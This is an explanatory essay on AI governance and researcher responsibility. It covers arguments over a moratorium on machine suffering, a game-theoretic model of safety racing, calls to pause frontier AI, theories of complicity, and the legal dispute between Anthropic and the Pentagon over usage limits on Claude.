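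*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that his argument rests on a category error. But the objection doesn't remove the risk unless somebody can show that no machine could suffer.

A better reply is that the premise about risk makes an exception for very good reasons, and curing most diseases is surely one. Metzinger gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness, which makes the exception narrower, but a cure for cancer would prevent a great deal of suffering. Everyone who has a child knowingly creates a being that will suffer, so his reasoning could also imply that nobody should have children, which few people believe. But parents can usually expect their child's life to be good, and nobody has grounds to expect this of a machine.

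Metzinger also admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to produce it. A complete ban until 2050 could therefore leave people facing the same decision then, with no better understanding of artificial suffering. It would make more sense to forbid making many copies of any system that plausibly meets his conditions, while letting researchers study a few under supervision.

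### Why developers race

Several companies and governments are deciding separately whether to build intelligent machines, though the discussion so far has treated humanity as making one decision. Each may cut corners because it fears losing to the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this problem.

Each of $n$ developers has an ability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow developers down, so the one with the highest $c - s$ finishes first. Its machine then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A developer scores 1 if it builds a working machine, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival builds a working machine, where $e$ is the enmity. When $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

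Suppose nobody knows how able anyone is, and a developer considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won one race in $n$ anyway, and in those races it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

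If this comes to more than 1, everyone chooses complete safety. With $\mu$ set to 1, the model gives these results:

| Developers | Enmity | What they know about ability | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nothing | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | Nothing | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Nothing | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Everything | 67% |

In the top row, each developer has an expected score of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would score 0.5, so both would prefer to slow down together. But a developer that slowed down alone would win only one race in eight, and its score would fall to 0.125. An agreement without inspections would be fragile, since either developer could raise its own score from 0.5 to about 0.54 by secretly cutting its safety to 0.8.

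The race is more dangerous when companies know each other's capabilities, because the leader can see how close its rival is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. This complicates the case for openness, since companies now publish scores that show who is ahead. But they also need to inspect one another to trust an agreement. It would help to share information about precautions and accidents more freely than information about capabilities.

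The model is exaggerated in some ways, since it has a single winner, no laws and no customers, and precautions only slow a developer down. In reality, a company can't easily sell an agent that breaks into other people's servers, so some safety work pays for itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. A company can evidently slow down without waiting for its rivals, at least for a short time after a serious enough incident.

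### Calls for a ban or a slowdown

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much and for how long. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that bans advanced AI everywhere, along with the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They set no end date, though Bostrom says they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, is narrower. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and political opponents such as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. The statement allows other AI, including medical programs, and its demand for public support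 partly answers the problem of consent. But it doesn't say how to enforce the ban or who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, while only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on this subject, and most people would say that a dangerous product should be safe before anyone builds it. The survey shows little enthusiasm for a race, but not how many people would still want a ban if it delayed a treatment they needed.

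The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 came from inside the industry. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 people signed on the first day, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and that all were employees of companies that build the most advanced models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324 and names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

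According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. Asking for such tools rather than a pause is what the race model would lead us to expect from developers who would slow down only if their rivals did too. The request is also easy to sign, because it commits nobody to slowing down now. Still, training inspectors and developing ways to check what a data centre is doing take years, so it would be foolish to start only after everyone had agreed to stop.

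Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating pace across the industry, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. In the model, the main weakness of an agreement is that companies can secretly cut corners, and evaluators could make that harder. Coordination between companies is harder to arrange because rivals who agree to produce less can break competition law, which is one reason they need a government's help.

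The American government has shown little interest in a slowdown. President Trump said in late September that the United States would not slow down. Yann LeCun also opposes a slowdown, which is consistent with his view that the risk is near zero, since that view gives him no reason to accept the drawbacks of a delay.

People who take the risk seriously can also oppose a pause because it might backfire. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced in a dangerous leap when the pause ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful surveillance system that could outlast the reason for it.

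These objections are much stronger against some kinds of pause than others. A company that is ahead can use its lead for extra safety work without any new law, but its pause ends when a rival catches up, and Bostrom says that today's leads last only a few months. A single government can impose a longer pause, but only on companies within its reach, and it may exempt its own army. An agreement between the United States and China to suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors at the biggest data centres, would avoid many of these problems. It would also be far less ambitious than a permanent ban and easier to end if it proved to be a mistake.

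## What researchers owe for the uses of their work

Governments may take years to reach such an agreement, and in the meantime researchers have to decide what to work on. Most of them will never kill or spy on anybody, but other people may use their work to do both. How much responsibility do the researchers bear when that happens?

### When building something makes you complicit

You are *complicit* in a wrong if you share responsibility for it because you helped someone else commit it. A locksmith who teaches an evening class isn't complicit when one of his students turns out to be a burglar, but he is complicit if he sells lock picks to a man who has just complained that his ex-wife changed the locks. The man is the main culprit because he chose to break in, but the locksmith is still partly responsible.

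A builder's share of responsibility for a harm depends on at least four things. The first is whether a sensible person in her position would have expected the harm. Being able to imagine it isn't enough, because people can imagine a misuse of almost anything. The second is her contribution, which is larger if the harm depends heavily on her work or if she tailored that work to the harmful use. The third is her power to limit, repair or withdraw the work after its release. The fourth is whether she had alternatives, such as safer ways of getting the same benefit, though these matter less if taking them would have required a great sacrifice.

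Suppose a program turns phone calls into searchable text, and a ministry uses it to find people who criticize the president:

| | Basic researcher | Product engineer | Laboratory head |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she did | Published a better method for recognizing speech | Built the tool that searches millions of calls for chosen words | Sold the system to the ministry |
| Foreseeability | Knew that somebody might use it for surveillance | Could guess the purpose from the specification | Knew the customer and its record |
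| Contribution | Small for this use, though many products rely on it | Large and specific | Decisive |
| Control after release | None | A little, through limits built in beforehand | Can cancel the contract and stop the updates |
| Alternatives | Could work on something else, with little effect on the ministry | Could object, ask for other work or resign | Could refuse this customer and sell to others |

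The laboratory head bears the most responsibility and the researcher the least. The engineer's share depends on what she knew. If her manager told her the tool was for call centres and she had no reason to doubt it, she did nothing wrong.

In other fields the researcher could be the most to blame. A biologist who publishes a way to make a virus spread more easily can't control how it is used either, but she can foresee a terrible misuse, and her contribution may be the hardest part of carrying it out. Since she knows before publishing that she will have no control afterwards, her lack of control is a weak excuse and a reason to take more care beforehand. The same applies to a company that releases an open-weight model.

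### The quarrel over speech recognition

Joseph Weizenbaum and John McCarthy argued about almost exactly this program in 1976. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had been paying several laboratories since 1971 to build machines that could understand connected speech. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that such machines would not help solve any pressing human problem but would make telephone calls much easier to monitor. He suspected that governments left most calls unmonitored only because listening took so many people.

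McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of implying that the Pentagon paid for the research in order to snoop. Weizenbaum denied this in his reply. He had said that the sponsor saw the project as a long step towards "a fully automated battlefield", and had separately predicted that large organizations would use it for snooping. He cited a New York Times report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted nearly all the cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and sorted it by computer. He thought the NSA left out telephone calls only because computers couldn't yet understand speech.

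The distinction between intended and foreseeable uses matters for complicity. A researcher can foresee a use of her work that her sponsor doesn't intend, so the sponsor's good intentions don't settle what she ought to expect.

Weizenbaum correctly predicted in 1976 that speech recognition would be used for surveillance. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA could convert phone calls into text that its analysts could search. But he was wrong about the benefits, and a researcher who followed his advice would have misjudged the work as a whole. Speech recognition now provides captions for deaf people and lets people who can't use their hands write letters.

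McCarthy was more worried about who would do the judging. He thought people who wanted to assess technology in advance were wrongly seeking "power of approval" over science, and that Weizenbaum was helping them. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, including work towards psychotherapy by computer. McCarthy pointed out that once people regard a colleague's work as an obscenity, they start to ask how to prevent it. He asked Weizenbaum to define obscene research and to explain how a graduate student in AI could be sure he wasn't guilty of it.

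The request is fair, because a rule that a student can't apply beforehand gives power to whoever interprets it afterwards. Weizenbaum's book offered a test for work that wasn't obscene in itself. Under it, researchers should avoid an application with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects unless it meets a pressing human need that nothing else can readily meet. But almost every successful technology has such effects, and Weizenbaum himself failed to see the needs that speech recognition would meet, so the student would still have been guessing.

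A student doesn't have to guess alone how research might be used. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The American government turned similar precautions into rules for the research it funded. Committees gained the power to approve some experiments, and the field still flourished. McCarthy, who asked Weizenbaum to state his position on this research, noted that the biologists seemed to worry only about something infectious escaping. A committee can check whether a laboratory's doors seal much more easily than it can judge what an intelligence agency will do with a published method in 20 years, especially if the same government pays for the research.

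### "Somebody else would have done it"

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. This is the *replaceability argument*, the claim that doing harmful work is excusable because somebody else would do it anyway. Hinton's word "excuse" suggests that he wasn't entirely convinced.

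Suppose you would cause harm $H_1$ by taking a job. If you refuse, there is a probability $q$ that somebody else takes it and causes harm $H_2$. The expected difference you make is

$$D = H_1 - qH_2.$$

Joining a harmful project adds no expected harm if a replacement is certain and would be just as harmful as you. But if a project will kill 1,000 people and there is a 90% chance that it would go ahead without you, joining adds 100 expected deaths. People who say "somebody else would do it" often mean "somebody else would probably do it", which is a much weaker excuse.

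An AI laboratory's star researchers can't easily claim that $q$ is close to 1 and that their replacements would be as good. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company doesn't offer that much if it thinks the next applicant will do equally well.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines 100 villagers about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one bowl. The following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anybody's lunch.

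Glover concluded that if it takes 100 acts like yours to cause a noticeable harm, you have caused a hundredth of it, rather than none. This reasoning applies well to research that many people each advance a little. If a thousand engineers each make a surveillance system slightly better, they can't all be innocent of the harm it does.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, so each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. Parfit thought that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm somebody, even if it makes no difference by itself.

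This doesn't quite refute Hinton's excuse, however. Both gunmen fired, but the person who would have replaced Hinton never did the work, so there is no second act to combine with Hinton's. Parfit's principle applies better to what actually happened, since Hinton and many others made the technology together. Each is responsible for a part of it if they could have foreseen the danger. In the 1980s, when Hinton did some of his most important work, neural networks could do very little, and hardly anybody could have foreseen the danger.

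The argument that someone else will do the work if you refuse is strongest when your replacement would be worse. Bernard Williams described a chemist called George who needs work and is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a more zealous man will take it. If only the results matter, George should accept. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be making the weapons, after building his life around opposing them.

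Williams was right that it matters whose act it is, but how much it matters depends on the act. A gunman can't excuse a murder by pointing out that his employer had a second gunman ready. George's case is less clear, because he might slow the work down, and nobody yet knows whether anyone will use the weapons. So the replaceability argument succeeds when a replacement is almost certain and would do at least as much harm, and when the work isn't seriously wrong in itself. It applies much better to an accountant at a gambling company than to an engineer who builds a tool for finding dissidents.

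Researchers who excuse themselves by arguing that somebody else would have invented their method also have to give up some of the credit for its medical uses, since somebody else would have made those possible too. Hinton can't use this argument to avoid blame and still take full credit for every tumour found by medical software built on the method.

A group of researchers may be able to stop a project by refusing to work on it, even if each of them could sincerely say that their own refusal was pointless. If a project needs 20 specialists and only 25 people in the world are qualified, it can go ahead if any one of them refuses, but not if six do.

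### Should careful people build first?

A related argument is that if somebody is going to build a dangerous machine, it should be somebody careful. OpenAI's founders said something like this about Google in 2015, and several of OpenAI's senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly to put more weight on safety.

The trouble is that a careful newcomer also adds a competitor. Suppose the existing companies run a 30% risk of disaster. A new company would run only a 10% risk, and has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. If its arrival makes the others hurry, so that their risk rises to $x$, the overall risk stays the same when

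$$0.25 \times 10\% + 0.75x = 30\%,$$

which gives an $x$ of about 37%. So if the newcomer's arrival raises its rivals' risk by more than about seven percentage points, everybody is less safe than before, however careful it is. The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But in the race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors could make disaster much more likely. A newcomer can also lower its rivals' risk, by sharing safety research or by showing customers that a safer product is possible.

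The argument is also hard to stop using. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wasn't close to having one, and Joseph Rotblat left. He is generally thought to have been the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds. The others had reasons to stay, such as ending the war with Japan, but for many these were not the reasons they had joined. Anyone who joins an AI company to be the careful one should therefore decide beforehand what would make her leave, and preferably tell somebody.

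### What refusals have achieved

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas was earning $1,000 a day on a panel that advised the Pentagon about computing for Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned that June and explained why in eight short essays. He argued that nobody could ever trust the software, because it would have to work the first time, in a battle nobody could rehearse, against an enemy trying to defeat it. He had nothing against military work and had advised the Navy for years.

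Parnas later wrote that some colleagues privately agreed with him but wanted to take the money because the government would spend it anyway and it would pay for good research. He thought professionals remain responsible for their own actions and must ask whether a project can do what its sponsors promise the public.

The panel continued without Parnas, and the government spent about $30 billion on the programme over the following years. But he had given reasons that other engineers could check, and critics of the programme used them throughout the debate in Congress and the press. His refusal probably did more to inform the public than any report he could have written for the panel.

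The protest at Google in 2018 had a more immediate effect. The company had a contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google shouldn't be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

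The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. So the employees changed what Google did for less than seven years and barely slowed the Pentagon. They had a great deal of power while Google feared losing them, but nothing obliged it to keep its promise afterwards.

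Individual resignations have mostly produced publicity. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, saying it had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI had already begun to break up his team. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, and the agreement went ahead.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it wouldn't take back their shares, so others could speak out at much less risk.

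Leaving can also make a safety team less alert to danger. If the most worried tenth resigns, nobody left at the company will view the next warning with the same concern. Resigning makes most sense for someone who has lost the argument inside the company and knows something outsiders need to hear.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company has more power to refuse than an employee, because it can withhold the product. Anthropic tried this in 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts.

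American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human supervision, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

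Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic didn't agree to all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflict, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while forcing Anthropic to provide it implies that the government can't do without it.

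Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning one of his under-secretaries, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

### The government's case

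The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that Congress and the courts determine which military actions are lawful, and voters can remove the people who order them, but nobody elected Amodei. People who like his two limits might object if a company whose politics they dislike set its own. In 2022, by his own account, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. It is uncomfortable that one businessman could make that decision, whether or not it was right.

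The government also argued that it couldn't rely on Claude in an emergency. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a meeting in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive later asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that media reports Anthropic submitted identified this operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander might reasonably want to know this before an operation.

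Thayer (2026) gives the view of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of something essential creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

These are good reasons to buy from another company, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. They are weaker reasons for forbidding contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. The phrase "all lawful uses" also protects people only as far as the law does. If no law forbids an agency from buying location records and having a machine search them for everyone who attended a protest, the search is a lawful use.

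Anthropic's two limits differ in how much its expertise bears on them. Whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets is a technical question, and Claude's makers know more about it than the Pentagon does, much as Parnas knew more about software than the generals did. They have no special expertise on how much surveillance Americans should put up with, so their view on that is one opinion among many, though they may still refuse to take part, as anyone may.

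### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
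| Does a good motive help the company? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | Against Anthropic, by two judges to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo that Michael finished after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. The memo warned of "backdoors", but the evidence showed that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. Lin also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

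In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Judge Neomi Rao joined his opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users from doing what they wanted more than once. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted this training as "manipulating" the product, and thought the law concerns what a supplier does rather than why. According to RedState, Katsas saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

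The different wording of the laws explains much of the disagreement. The judges also reviewed different measures. Lin considered the order to every agency and the ban on all business with contractors, while the law at issue in Washington covers only what the government buys and what contractors use in its work. But the judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, which the difference in wording doesn't explain.

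Lin and Katsas also emphasized different facts about the technology. Lin wrote that the two limits on the government's version of Claude were purely contractual, so the software did nothing to enforce them. The one refusal she discusses in detail happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. Katsas was thinking about what might come next, and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a defence system might "fail to engage". Both can be right, because a model that can't change today will be replaced by a newly trained one next year. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch the cruder refusals,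 though perhaps not one that appears only in unusual circumstances.

Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat. Her objection matters well beyond AI. The majority's definition would also seem to cover a company that programs its drones not to fly near airports, because the company has deliberately restricted what its product does.

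On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude.

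The refusal didn't keep AI out of the uses Anthropic objected to. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and Hegseth made the replaceability argument from the buyer's side in his remark about other suppliers. But the refusal did force the government to defend its position in public and in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If their employers had kept the same two limits, Hegseth would have had far fewer other suppliers.

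### What researchers, codes and laws require

In 2024 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Just over half thought the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, compared with about one in eight members of the British public. The researchers may understand the technology better, or they may think well of it because it is their work. Either way, the gap weakens McCarthy's case for leaving approval to scientists, because they would be judging risks borne by a public that is much less optimistic than they are.

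In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers about their duties. More than half strongly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only about 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics software. A majority wanted institutions to review research for possible harms before publication. Holding these opinions required little sacrifice, and the survey came before most of the field's commercial success.

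Professional codes now include something similar. Under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, members must avoid harm, take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning, and report signs of danger. If their managers do nothing, they may have to blow the whistle. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks authors to consider the harms their work could do, so McCarthy's graduate student at least has a list of questions to answer. But the ACM can only expel members, and people don't need to belong to it to write software, whereas doctors need a licence to practise.

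Some laws protect people who report dangers from AI, but their coverage is limited. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, protects some employees of the largest AI developers who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so a programmer who notices something alarming may not qualify. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

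These laws all cover disclosure, so none of them helps an engineer who has nothing secret to reveal but doesn't want to build a lawful weapon. Some countries let a doctor decline to perform an abortion and keep her job, but an employer can usually dismiss an engineer who declines to work on a weapon.
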